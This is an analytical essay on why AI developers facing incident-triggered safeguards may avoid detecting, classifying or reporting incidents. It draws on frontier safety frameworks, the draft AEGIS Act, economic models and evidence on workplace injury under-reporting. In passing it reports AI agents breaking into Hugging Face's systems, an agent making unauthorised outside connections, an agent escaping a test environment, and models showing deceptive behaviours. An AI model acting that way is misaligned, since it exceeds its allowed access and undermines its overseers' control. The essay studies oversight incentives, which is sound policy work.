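# Incentives to avoid detecting incidents when reports trigger costly safeguards

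## How an incident report can oblige an AI developer to act

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published policies on when they would slow down, restrict or secure their work. Members of the US Congress have drafted bills with similar aims. Under such rules, a developer could be obliged to adopt a safeguard after an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its operator had not authorised. A safeguard is a protective measure that burdens the developer, such as a pause in training, a limit on who may use a model, or stronger security for the model's files.

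Incident reports let other people learn of a danger and respond to it. But when the company that files the report must also carry out the response, it is better off having nothing to report. It can achieve this by preventing incidents, which is the rule's purpose. It can also fail to find them, misclassify them or conceal them. How tempted it is to avoid reporting in these other ways depends first on the trigger, the stated condition that brings the safeguard into force.

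### Capability triggers and harm triggers

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test its models for, which results would concern it and what it would then do. Most rest on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if this condition is met, we will adopt these safeguards". Holden Karnofsky gave an early general statement of the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had agreed to write something similar by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that year. According to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), the signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training and to be open about how they carried out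 their promises. They could still withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, so they kept much of the judgement about what to disclose.

In a second essay, Karnofsky (2024) gave the standard form of the promise: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if it has to. For example, if tests show that a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the developer must have strong misuse protections working before it releases the model. Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether serious AI risks are close can still agree on what should happen if a model shows such a capability. A sceptic who expects no model to show one gives up little by signing.

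The condition in that example is a capability trigger, which concerns what a model can do and can be met before anyone is harmed. A harm trigger concerns something that has already happened, such as a model helping someone carry out an attack, an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, or losses from such events passing a set sum. Somebody has to run a test to set off a capability trigger, while a harm trigger requires somebody to notice an event, work out that an AI system caused it and record it as an incident.

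Some proposed triggers fall between these two. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise that people might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if an AI showed any of a list of apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviours. It argues that models have since shown, or nearly shown, every behaviour on the list, and that companies should therefore pause. No company made that promise, so the argument doesn't oblige any of them to pause, but it shows that a trigger can be based on observed behaviour without any casualties or repair costs.

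Safety engineers make a related distinction between lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, and leading indicators, which measure the state of the protections before any harm. If a chemical plant has a tank of flammable liquid with an alarm that sounds when the level gets too high, the number of times the tank has overflowed is a lagging indicator, and the share of alarm tests that are overdue is a leading one. Suppose neglect of the alarm leads to one overflow every ten years on average, and overflows come at random. The plant still has a chance of about 61 per cent (e to the power of −0.5) of getting through five years without one, so a clean record over that period would be weak evidence that the alarm was being maintained.

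A count of harms is still an attractive trigger because it measures what people care about. A capability test is only a proxy, so somebody has to argue from a score to a danger in the world, and that argument is easy to dispute. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who hold that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose later. They want tighter limits on AI and were not arguing for harm triggers, but their objection has much less force against a rule that applies only after a death or a break-in, because such a rule doesn't require anyone to forecast the harm.

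The drawback is that the rule takes effect late, which matters a great deal if the harm is large or irreversible. It also depends on a record made at the time of the incident. Developers can weaken capability tests too, by testing half-heartedly or not at all, but a regulator with access to the model can order a new test. If a developer kept no logs of an incident, the regulator can't recover them by running the incident again.

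### Incidents in the companies' own frameworks

The four developers built their frameworks mainly on capability triggers. In the versions that applied during 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter security and deployment standards to capability thresholds. Meta's Frontier AI Framework started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the ways a model might cause them, but it too was based on what a model would make possible rather than what one had done.

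Few clauses tied a safeguard to an observed incident, and those that did were weak. The closest was Anthropic's, which required the company to show, for models above certain thresholds, that it would find and fix breaches of its protections, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), fast enough that they did not make catastrophic misuse meaningfully easier. This required Anthropic to repair a failed safeguard, but not to halt training or withdraw the model. None of the four frameworks, in those versions, set a number of incidents or an amount of damage that would by itself require either step. OpenAI's framework included harm figures of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but OpenAI used them to define the severe harm it wanted to prevent. Companies revise these documents often and need nobody's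 permission, so the absence of a clause in one year's version is weak evidence about the next.

A developer that pauses after an incident is therefore mostly using its own discretion. A developer can also adopt costly safeguards without an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January. The aim was to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and improve its alignment. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the delay was at least six weeks and Amodei ruled out an incident as its cause.

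An incident can set off a capability trigger even if the framework has no harm trigger, because it can be very good evidence of a capability. If an AI agent breaks into a real company's network, its developer learns something about the agent's hacking ability that a laboratory exercise might have missed. A framework with a cyber threshold then gives the developer a reason to reassess the model. The incentive to overlook incidents may therefore be stronger than the frameworks' wording suggests.

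### A proposed legal trigger: the draft AEGIS Act

Legislators have gone further than the companies in basing triggers on specific amounts of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all current US bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, generally more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

The draft AEGIS Act is a useful example because the developer, Anthropic, proposed the terms itself. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,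 or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. These match three of the four areas of concern in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*; the fourth is the automation of AI research.

The draft's trigger uses thresholds based on harm, but it can apply before the harm occurs. To meet the threshold for deaths, someone has to persuade a court that more than fifty people might soon die.

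Only the Department of Commerce could seek an order blocking a model, by petitioning the federal district court in Washington. The draft barred every other federal agency and official from suspending one. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would review each developer periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the listed kinds. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the court would decide every question without deferring to them or to Commerce. The court would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to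 weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He pointed out that a court could halt a model's use inside the company as well as its release. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and disputed most of it. He argued that AI mistakes may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He noted that workplace safety law already comes close to this, since the responsible official can get a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer.

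Mowshowitz also applied the thresholds to a real case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents from OpenAI. He wrote that the incident would not have triggered anything, because it caused neither fifty deaths nor a billion dollars of damage. This looks too strong as a claim about reporting, because Cimino said the draft had a separate duty to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Mowshowitz's claim is better supported when applied to the power to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observed in November that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. Commerce would have had to argue that a modest event showed a catastrophe was imminent, and to do so it would have needed detailed knowledge of what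 the agents did and how close they came to something worse.

Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later in October, a separate Senate bill stalled, partly over the same power to stop a model. Anthropic had objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to unnamed sources of the news outlet Punchbowl, relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the AEGIS text as an early, private draft.

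On 30 November Amodei published a different outline, based on a capability trigger. The government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI welcomed much of the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of it. Meanwhile, attention in Congress had moved to a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two sponsors was reworking it, partly to expand the reporting of safety incidents.

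### Not looking, not counting, not telling

Under all of these rules, the developer that pays for the safeguard also controls most of the evidence that would require it. The developer runs the model, keeps the logs, decides how long to store them and employs the people who read them. An outsider may notice an incident that affects them, as a company does when it finds an intruder in its own network, but an event that stays inside the developer's systems leaves traces only there. Outside evaluators help less when the developer chooses and pays them, and Mowshowitz warned that under the AEGIS draft such an evaluator would probably be the government's only observer inside the laboratory. Other proposals address the evidence directly. A bill described in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* would make companies report certain incidents to the Department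 of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, the automatic record of what a system did.

A developer can use its control of the evidence at different points, and any remedy depends on which point it is. Suppose an AI agent connects to an outside server without permission during a routine test.

If a company doesn't look, nobody there learns of the connection. The system may have kept no log of outgoing traffic, or nobody may have had the job of reading it. This may not be deliberate, since monitoring takes money and engineers' time, but outsiders can't distinguish a company that never budgeted for it from one that chose not to know.

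Even after somebody has seen the connection, the company can avoid counting it as an incident. The engineer who finds it may file it as a configuration error, or a manager may rule that it was a near miss (an event that could have become an incident but did not) because the server returned nothing of value. Some of these rulings will be correct, and honest people disagree about borderline cases. But when counting an event as an incident would trigger an obligation to act, the company has a reason to resolve its doubts by not counting it.

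The simplest way for a company to avoid the obligations a report would trigger is to withhold information. The company knows about the event and accepts that it was an incident, but doesn't report it, reports it late, or leaves out the important part.

The number of reports doesn't show whether a developer had few incidents or failed to detect, classify or report many of them. Let N be the number of incidents that occur, d the share that the developer detects, c the share of those that it classes as incidents and t the share of those that it reports. The number of reports is then N × d × c × t. A developer with 40 incidents and a value of one half for each share files five reports. So does a developer with five incidents that detects, classes and reports them all. Neither developer would reach a trigger set at ten reports, and both would reach one set at five.

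The three behaviours also leave different evidence. A company that does not tell has documents about the incident, which an employee or a court order can expose. A company that does not count has a record of the event and of its decision about it, which an auditor can read and dispute. A company that does not look has neither kind of record. It knows of no incidents, so a duty to report known incidents does not apply to it, and if a regulator later asks what happened, its staff can truthfully say they do not know.

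## When it pays a developer not to look

A developer that doesn't look for incidents also saves the cost of looking. But an incident it misses may continue to do damage, and someone else may discover it. A small model with invented numbers shows when not looking is worth the risk, and why one obvious remedy makes it more attractive.

### The developer's choice

Suppose an incident has occurred in the developer's systems with probability p. The developer can pay a sum of money c for monitoring, which finds any incident with probability d. Finding it spares the developer a private loss L, such as the damage that a faulty agent would go on doing to the developer's own files. If the authorities learn of the incident, the developer must adopt a safeguard that costs S. Outsiders discover the incident with probability q, whether or not the developer has found it. If they do, the developer must adopt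 the safeguard and also pay a penalty of F if it didn't know of the incident, or K if it knew and hid it. The developer pays no penalty if it reports the incident itself.

Let p = 0.2, d = 0.8 and q = 0.2, and let the sums of money, in millions of dollars, be c = 1, L = 10, S = 50 and F = 20. Once an incident has occurred, its average cost to the developer depends on what the developer does and on how severe the penalty for concealment is:

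| What the developer does | Expected cost | If K = 20 | If K = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the incident | L + q(S + F) | 24 | 24 |
| Finds and reports it | S | 50 | 50 |
| Finds and hides it | q(S + K) | 14 | 60 |

A developer that finds and reports an incident bears the cost in the second row instead of the one in the first. Its gain is L + q(S + F) − S, which simplifies to L + qF − (1 − q)S. The safeguard enters at only (1 − q) of its cost because there was a chance q that outsiders would have forced it on the developer anyway. Monitoring turns up an incident with probability p × d, so a developer that reports what it finds will monitor only if

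p × d × [L + qF − (1 − q)S] > c.

With these numbers the bracket is 10 + 4 − 40, or −26. Making monitoring cheaper doesn't help when the bracket is negative, because the developer would turn down even free monitoring software. It would like more accurate software even less, since each extra incident found would cost it another $26 million.

### Punishing concealment alone

If the penalty for concealment is $20 million, the developer monitors for incidents and fixes those it finds, but doesn't report them. Hiding an incident costs it $14 million on average, while reporting one costs $50 million. Finding and hiding an incident saves $10 million compared with never finding it. Monitoring has a 0.16 probability of finding an incident, so the expected gain is $1.6 million, which exceeds the $1 million cost of monitoring.

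A legislator who learned of this might raise the penalty for concealment to $250 million. Hiding would then cost $60 million on average, so the developer would report anything it found. But reporting a fault would leave it $26 million worse off than never knowing about it, so it would stop monitoring. The regulator would get no more reports than before, and the faults that the developer used to repair in secret would go unrepaired.

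An intermediate value of K is no better. The developer stops monitoring once K passes $38.75 million, but it would report a chance discovery only if K were above $200 million. K doesn't appear in the condition for monitoring and reporting, so no penalty for concealment, however large, can satisfy that condition by itself.

The same problem arises in corporate criminal law. American companies are liable for crimes that their employees commit in the course of their work, even against the company's express instructions. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this rule can discourage companies from monitoring their staff. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also makes prosecutors more likely to learn of the crimes that employees commit anyway, and the company pays for those. If the second effect is larger, a company can reduce its expected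 fines by monitoring less. This result depends on the company's liability being the same however hard it tried to catch the offender, so Arlen proposed making the fine depend on the company's monitoring effort.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) separated two kinds of spending that a company might cut. Preventive measures make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities find out. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. For an AI developer, cutting off an agent's access to the internet would be preventive, and logging its outgoing connections would be policing. A developer that expects every known incident to cost it money has a good reason to spend on prevention and may have a reason to avoid policing. It could therefore cut spending on logs while making a real effort to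 prevent incidents, and a regulator who sees only the prevention could easily be reassured.

Arlen and Kraakman recommended high penalties, with partial reductions for companies that police themselves. A company that had done everything required of it would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. For example, it would owe $40 million for a $10 million harm that had a one-in-four chance of being detected. Without this remaining penalty, companies would not bear the full cost of their activities and would do too much of the harmful ones.

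They also noticed that a company may be unable to make a believable promise to investigate and report misconduct, even if it is sincere, because it would have to do so after the misconduct, when investigating and reporting have become expensive. The if-then commitments of AI developers have the same weakness. A developer can sincerely promise to look for incidents and still face the costs in the table when the time comes.

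Hamdani and Klement argued that in professional firms, harsh penalties on the whole firm might discourage monitoring for misconduct. They were challenging the common view that the threat of going out of business gives firms a powerful reason to contain misconduct. Defenders of corporate criminal liability offer that view in reply to critics, who point to the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to show how disastrous a conviction can be.

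### The trail that an investigation leaves

In the model, outsiders are equally likely to discover an incident whether or not the developer has looked for it. This assumption makes monitoring look more attractive to the developer than it is, because an investigation produces log extracts, emails and a written finding that outsiders could find, and it increases the number of people who know about the incident.

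Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) based their analysis in *Environmental Self-Auditing* on this point. Their main example was Coors Brewing, which carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado. The review found that beer spilled during manufacturing gave off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the finding, and the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would not otherwise have known about.

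In one model, a firm must investigate before it can fix anything, and investigating raises the chance that the regulator catches it. An ordinary system of fines then leads firms to investigate too little, for two reasons. First, the firm may find problems that cost more to fix than the damage they do. It will leave these unfixed, but is now more likely to be fined for them. Second, the firm gains too little from finding problems that are worth fixing. Fixing one saves it only the fine it would have expected if it hadn't investigated, which is less than the harm because firms that don't investigate are seldom caught.

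The same effect can make monitoring unprofitable even for an AI developer that had been monitoring and hiding incidents. If K stays at $20 million but the records of an investigation raise the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected cost of hiding rises from $14 million to $21 million, and the gain from finding an incident shrinks from $10 million to $3 million. Multiplying that gain by 0.16 gives $0.48 million, which no longer covers the $1 million cost of monitoring.

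Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed larger fines for firms that had not investigated, set so that a firm would expect to pay the same whether it had looked or not. A regulator can rarely observe how hard a firm looked, but it can observe how a violation came to light. In their example, a firm that has investigated has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, and one that hasn't has a 15 per cent chance. Among the firms that get caught, a revealing internal document turns up in 70 per cent of cases if the firm had investigated and in 20 per cent if it had not. The regulator can then charge one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there isn't. Either kind of firm expects to pay exactly the harm it caused. (The article gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but its own percentages balance only at one and a third.)

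Under this scheme, an internal memo about a problem earns the company a lighter penalty because it shows that the company looked, whereas prosecutors usually treat such a memo as grounds for a heavier penalty because it proves that the company knew. Another of their proposals, inverse negligence, adds a fine whenever the regulator finds a problem that the firm would have chosen to fix had it known, so only firms that failed to investigate would pay it.

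To set the fines in these schemes, a regulator has to know how much an investigation changes the chance of detection, and for inverse negligence it also has to know what repairs cost. The Environmental Protection Agency could try to estimate these across thousands of similar plants. A regulator of the few companies that train the most advanced AI models would have far less data.

### A duty to disclose is a reason not to know

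Duties to disclose product risks raise a similar problem. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because some silent firms have never run the tests, so firms that know their products are dangerous can pass for firms that don't know. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm has to publish whatever it finds, so the results are worth less to it and fewer firms pay for tests.

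The duty to disclose can leave the public better or worse off, because buyers learn everything that firms know, but firms know less. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for which effect is larger. More testing isn't always a benefit either. Using an earlier model, Shavell found in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that people who may keep quiet about what they learn have too strong an incentive to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

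An AI developer under a trigger has even less reason to look for incidents than the firms in these models have to test their products. A manufacturer that tests its product can advertise good results and adjust its price after bad ones, so the value of information in Polinsky and Shavell's model falls under mandatory disclosure but stays above zero. A developer that searches for incidents can't advertise what it finds, and what it finds brings on the safeguard. The value of looking can therefore be negative, as in the example.

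Ordering companies to look would leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much information firms gathered, it should make them disclose all of it, but in practice regulators can specify only the tests they think of. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. A duty to monitor AI systems would have similar gaps, which would matter more because the systems change so quickly.

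Their model also assumes that the state can sometimes find out whether a firm knew about a risk. The state can use subpoenas and testimony under oath, which a private auditor lacks. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, assumed the opposite in studying laws that require firms to report computer break-ins. In their model, an audit can't distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it. They found that it may be hard to set a penalty at which such a law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports would reduce losses.

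The worked example suggests one reason for this. If the regulator can't distinguish ignorance from concealment, it has to charge the same penalty for both. The developer then no longer gains by staying ignorant, so it keeps monitoring. But it hides what it finds unless the common penalty is at least $200 million, and a penalty of that size also falls on an honest developer whose monitoring misses an incident, as it does one time in five in this example.

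Not every reporting duty discourages detection. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that firms required to share security information may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although how authorities enforce the duty can shift spending back towards prevention. But they modelled only a duty to share information. A company has a much stronger reason not to detect incidents if reporting one also obliges it to stop work or withdraw a product.

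### What would make monitoring pay

The developer in the earlier example, which faces a $250 million penalty for concealment, has stopped looking for incidents. Monitoring costs $1 million and detects an incident with probability 0.16, so it is worthwhile only if each detected incident is worth more than $6.25 million to the developer. At present each one costs it $26 million, so the value of a detected incident would have to rise by more than $32.25 million to justify monitoring.

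One way is to make outside discovery more likely. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the safeguard will probably arrive whatever the developer does, so reporting less often triggers a safeguard the developer would have escaped. The bracket becomes 10 + 14 − 15, or 9, and monitoring brings in $1.44 million for its $1 million cost. Monitoring breaks even when q is about 0.66, which is hard to achieve if the incident left traces only in the developer's own systems. The penalty for concealment still matters, because with K at $20 million, hiding an incident is very slightly cheaper for the developer than reporting it, even with q at 0.7.

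Another way is to make the safeguard cheaper only for developers that report themselves. If the safeguard still costs $50 million after outside discovery, monitoring pays once the cost after a self-report is below $17.75 million. If the regulator made the safeguard cheaper for everybody, it would have to bring the cost below about $9.7 million, because developers would also have less to fear from being caught.

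Alternatively, the government or an industry fund could leave the safeguard as it is and pay the developer more than $32.25 million for each incident it reports. This is the same to the developer as the cheaper safeguard, but it differs for everyone else because the protection stays in place and someone has to fund the payments.

Raising the penalty for ignorance, as Pfaff and Sanchirico recommend, also works in principle. If F applied to every developer that didn't know of an incident, it would have to exceed $181.25 million. If the regulator could tell which developers had monitored and kept F at $20 million for them, a penalty above $149 million for the others would be enough.

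These are large changes, but a regulator could combine smaller ones. If q rose only to 0.4, monitoring would pay as long as the safeguard cost a self-reporting developer no more than $31.75 million, up from $17.75 million when q is 0.2.

### Waiving a penalty and waiving a safeguard

Economists have a well-developed argument for treating offenders more leniently if they confess, though it may not apply directly to AI incidents. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers an authority that catches only some offenders. Suppose it catches one in ten and fines each of them $100,000. An offender who stays silent then faces an expected fine of $10,000. If the authority offers to accept $10,000, or very slightly less, from anyone who confesses, offenders will confess. They pay the same on average as before, so the offence is no more attractive,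 and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess. Offenders who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a fixed sum instead of risking the full fine.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail, for example when a firm doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Their discount for self-reporting leads offenders who know about their violations to report them, but by itself it gives other offenders little reason to find out. It might even do some harm if a regulator took the resulting reports as proof that companies were looking hard for violations.

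Their argument also relies on the sanction being a fine. In their main model, taking money from an offender costs society nothing, and the authority can set any amount. A fine usually improves safety mainly by giving people a reason to be careful before anyone has to pay it. An authority that forgives the fine in return for a report loses some of that deterrence, which is why Kaplow and Shavell charge confessors the expected fine and Arlen and Kraakman keep some liability in place. But the loss of safety is small, because the report lets engineers repair the fault and forgiving the fine doesn't leave anyone exposed to that fault.

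Safeguards triggered by an incident address the danger that remains afterward. If an AI agent has broken out of a test environment, a pause gives engineers time to find out how, and stronger security may stop the next agent from doing the same. Waiving these safeguards as a reward for reporting would bring regulators more reports but leave the danger in place, which defeats the purpose of the trigger.

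An amnesty from penalties can do little in this example. With K at $20 million, hiding an incident costs the developer $14 million on average, so by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, reporting it should cost no more than that. Reporting costs $50 million, all of it for the safeguard. The model already charges no penalty to a developer that reports itself, so the regulator has no fine to waive. Malani and Laxminarayan have modelled a similar case, in which a country expects trade restrictions after it reports a disease outbreak.

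A regulator can lower S somewhat with little loss of safety, because S is what the safeguard costs the developer, not a measure of how much it protects. The regulator might review a self-reported incident quickly, so that a pause ends as soon as the engineers have shown that the fault is gone. It might also restrict only the ability that caused the trouble and let the rest of the model stay on sale. But lowering S from $50 million to $17.75 million would take a reduction of almost two thirds, and it is unlikely that so much of a well-designed safeguard's cost is waste.

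### Forces outside the model

The model leaves out reputation, which can strengthen or weaken the incentive to look. Customers may leave a developer that announces an incident, which adds to the cost of reporting. They may also leave one that turns out to have missed an incident or covered it up, which adds to F or K. If the public punishes developers more for disclosing incidents than for missing them, the developer has even less reason to look.

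It also treats the developer as a single decision-maker, although people within a company have different aims. An engineer may search for faults out of professional pride or concern for the public, regardless of the effect on profits. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may prefer not to hear about them. Staff who know of a hidden incident can tell a journalist or a regulator, so a company with conscientious employees takes a greater risk by hiding incidents, and perhaps by letting employees learn of them.

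Companies also monitor their systems for reasons unrelated to any trigger, such as catching thieves, preventing breakdowns and keeping customers. These benefits count toward L, and if L were above $42.25 million, the developer in the example would monitor and report even under the current rules. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore weakest for incidents that badly hurt the developer itself. Insurance can weaken the developer's own reason to monitor, because the insurer pays for part of the loss, but it can also restore some of it if the insurer asks for evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims, which would make it expensive for an insured developer to have no logs.

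The model covers a single incident, but an unrepaired fault may cause another one next month. If the fault gives outsiders five separate chances to discover it, each with probability 0.2, the chance that they succeed at least once is about 67 per cent, just over the level of q at which monitoring pays. A developer that thinks far enough ahead might therefore monitor, although one that is racing to release its next model may not. Repeated incidents also change the cost of a report. Once a safeguard is in force, a second report may cost nothing more. If it takes ten incidents to trigger the safeguard, the tenth report costs far more than any of the first nine.

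The most important omission is harm to other people. Suppose that an undetected incident will cost the public $100 million, and that the safeguard would prevent this if the incident came to light in time. Penalties only move money from one party to another, so they cancel out for society as a whole. Finding and reporting the incident is then worth L + (1 − q)(100 − S), or $50 million, to society. At a probability of 0.16, monitoring has an expected benefit of $8 million and costs $1 million. The developer won't pay for monitoring because most of the benefit goes to others, while the developer bears the cost of the safeguard.

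Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would remove this conflict. Under such a rule, the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model want to know how dangerous their products are. But victims can't claim anything until they learn who harmed them, which is harder if the developer keeps no logs. The calculation also assumes that the trigger is sensible. If the safeguard would prevent less than about $45 million of harm, monitoring that led to it would not be worth $1 million to society either, and the developer's reluctance to look would be a sign that the trigger was too broad.

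## Injury bonuses and suppressed reports in industry

Employers have long used rate-based incentives, which reward workers and managers for a low count or rate of reported injuries, so workplace safety offers evidence on how people behave when a reported incident costs them money. The sums are usually tiny compared with the cost of pausing an AI model, but investigators have still found injuries as serious as broken bones missing from the records.

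American employers have to keep a log of "recordable" work injuries. An injury is recordable if it causes death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid, or if a health professional diagnoses a significant injury or illness. The injury rate is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In a crew of ten, leaving one injury unreported can therefore lower the year's rate from 10 to 0.

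### From the crew's prize to the contractor's bid

The simplest rate-based incentive is a prize for workers. An employer might pay everyone $100 for a year without a reported injury, or hold a prize draw open only to people who have not been hurt. Several experts interviewed for GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, thought such programs could discourage reporting. Workers have the most reason not to report an injury when it is minor or easy to hide and the reward is large.

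Team prizes add peer pressure. Suppose an employer promises each member of a ten-person crew $500 if nobody gets hurt. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $500 and costs the other nine a total of $4,500, and they will know who reported the injury.

Foremen and managers may also have bonuses that depend on the injury rate, and they have more ways to keep that rate low because they help decide what happens after an accident. They can keep the treatment within the definition of first aid. Under the federal rules, closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid but stitches are medical treatment, so the choice between them can determine whether the cut goes in the log. They can also bring the injured person straight back on light duty, which avoids a day away from work. Light duty can itself make an injury recordable, but the manager can argue that the easier tasks were part of the person's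 normal job.

Companies have their own reasons to want a low injury rate, since insurers use it to set premiums and customers ask for it before awarding contracts. GAO estimated that 31 per cent of US manufacturers did contract work in 2010 and that customers had asked about a third of these for their injury rates. Of the manufacturers that had been asked, 38 per cent had rate-based programs, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Fear of losing bids may explain the difference, but company size may too. Large manufacturers were more than three times as likely as small ones to have such programs, and customers may ask large suppliers for their rates more often.

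Regulators can add to the pressure to underreport. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses injury records to choose which sites to inspect. Its Voluntary Protection Programs exempt employers from routine inspections if they have exemplary safety systems and relatively low injury rates. This comes closest to the position of an AI developer under a harm trigger, since reporting few incidents spares the company from official intervention.

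These incentives can reinforce one another. A contractor that needs a low injury rate to win work may pay its managers for achieving one, and the managers may offer prizes to their crews. Everyone from the injured worker to the chief executive then benefits when an injury goes unrecorded.

### A common practice with little research behind it

GAO estimated from a survey that 25 per cent of manufacturers with more than ten employees had safety incentive programs in 2010. Rate-based programs were used by 22 per cent, and 14 per cent had behaviour-based programs, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement or wearing protective gear. Many had both. Nearly three-quarters of those with rate-based programs rewarded workers for having no reported injuries. More manufacturers disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour (69 per cent) or tested for drugs or alcohol after an incident (56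 per cent) than had incentive programs.

Little research had tested whether these programs suppress reports. GAO searched a decade of peer-reviewed work and kept 26 American studies of workplace safety, six of which evaluated incentive programs. Only two of those six measured the effect on reporting, and neither found one. One asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, so it measured what the nurses believed or remembered. The other covered only behaviour-based programs, which give workers no direct reason to hide an injury.

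Three of the remaining studies found that incentive programs reduced injury rates. But one would expect a lower rate whether a program prevented injuries or hid them. Two of these studies also combined rate-based and behaviour-based programs. The third separated them and found lower injury rates with behaviour-based programs but no effect from rate-based ones. GAO judged that limitations in all six studies prevented general conclusions about reporting. Researchers rarely have access to workers' medical records, so they can't identify the people who were hurt but didn't report it.

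The evidence about drug testing was slightly better. Alison Morantz and Alexandre Mas studied a large retail chain and found signs that testing employees after accidents discouraged them from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. This supports the idea that people report less when reporting has unpleasant consequences, but it doesn't show how they respond to bonuses.

Researchers can work around the missing medical records by comparing official injury logs with insurance claims for the same work, as Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti did for construction firms in 2008. The logs omitted many of the injuries behind the claims. The gap was larger at firms with a poor safety climate, where employees thought their firm cared less about safety, but firms with a good climate also left injuries out. The comparison is strong evidence of under-reporting because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory,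 but it tested the effect of safety climate rather than bonuses.

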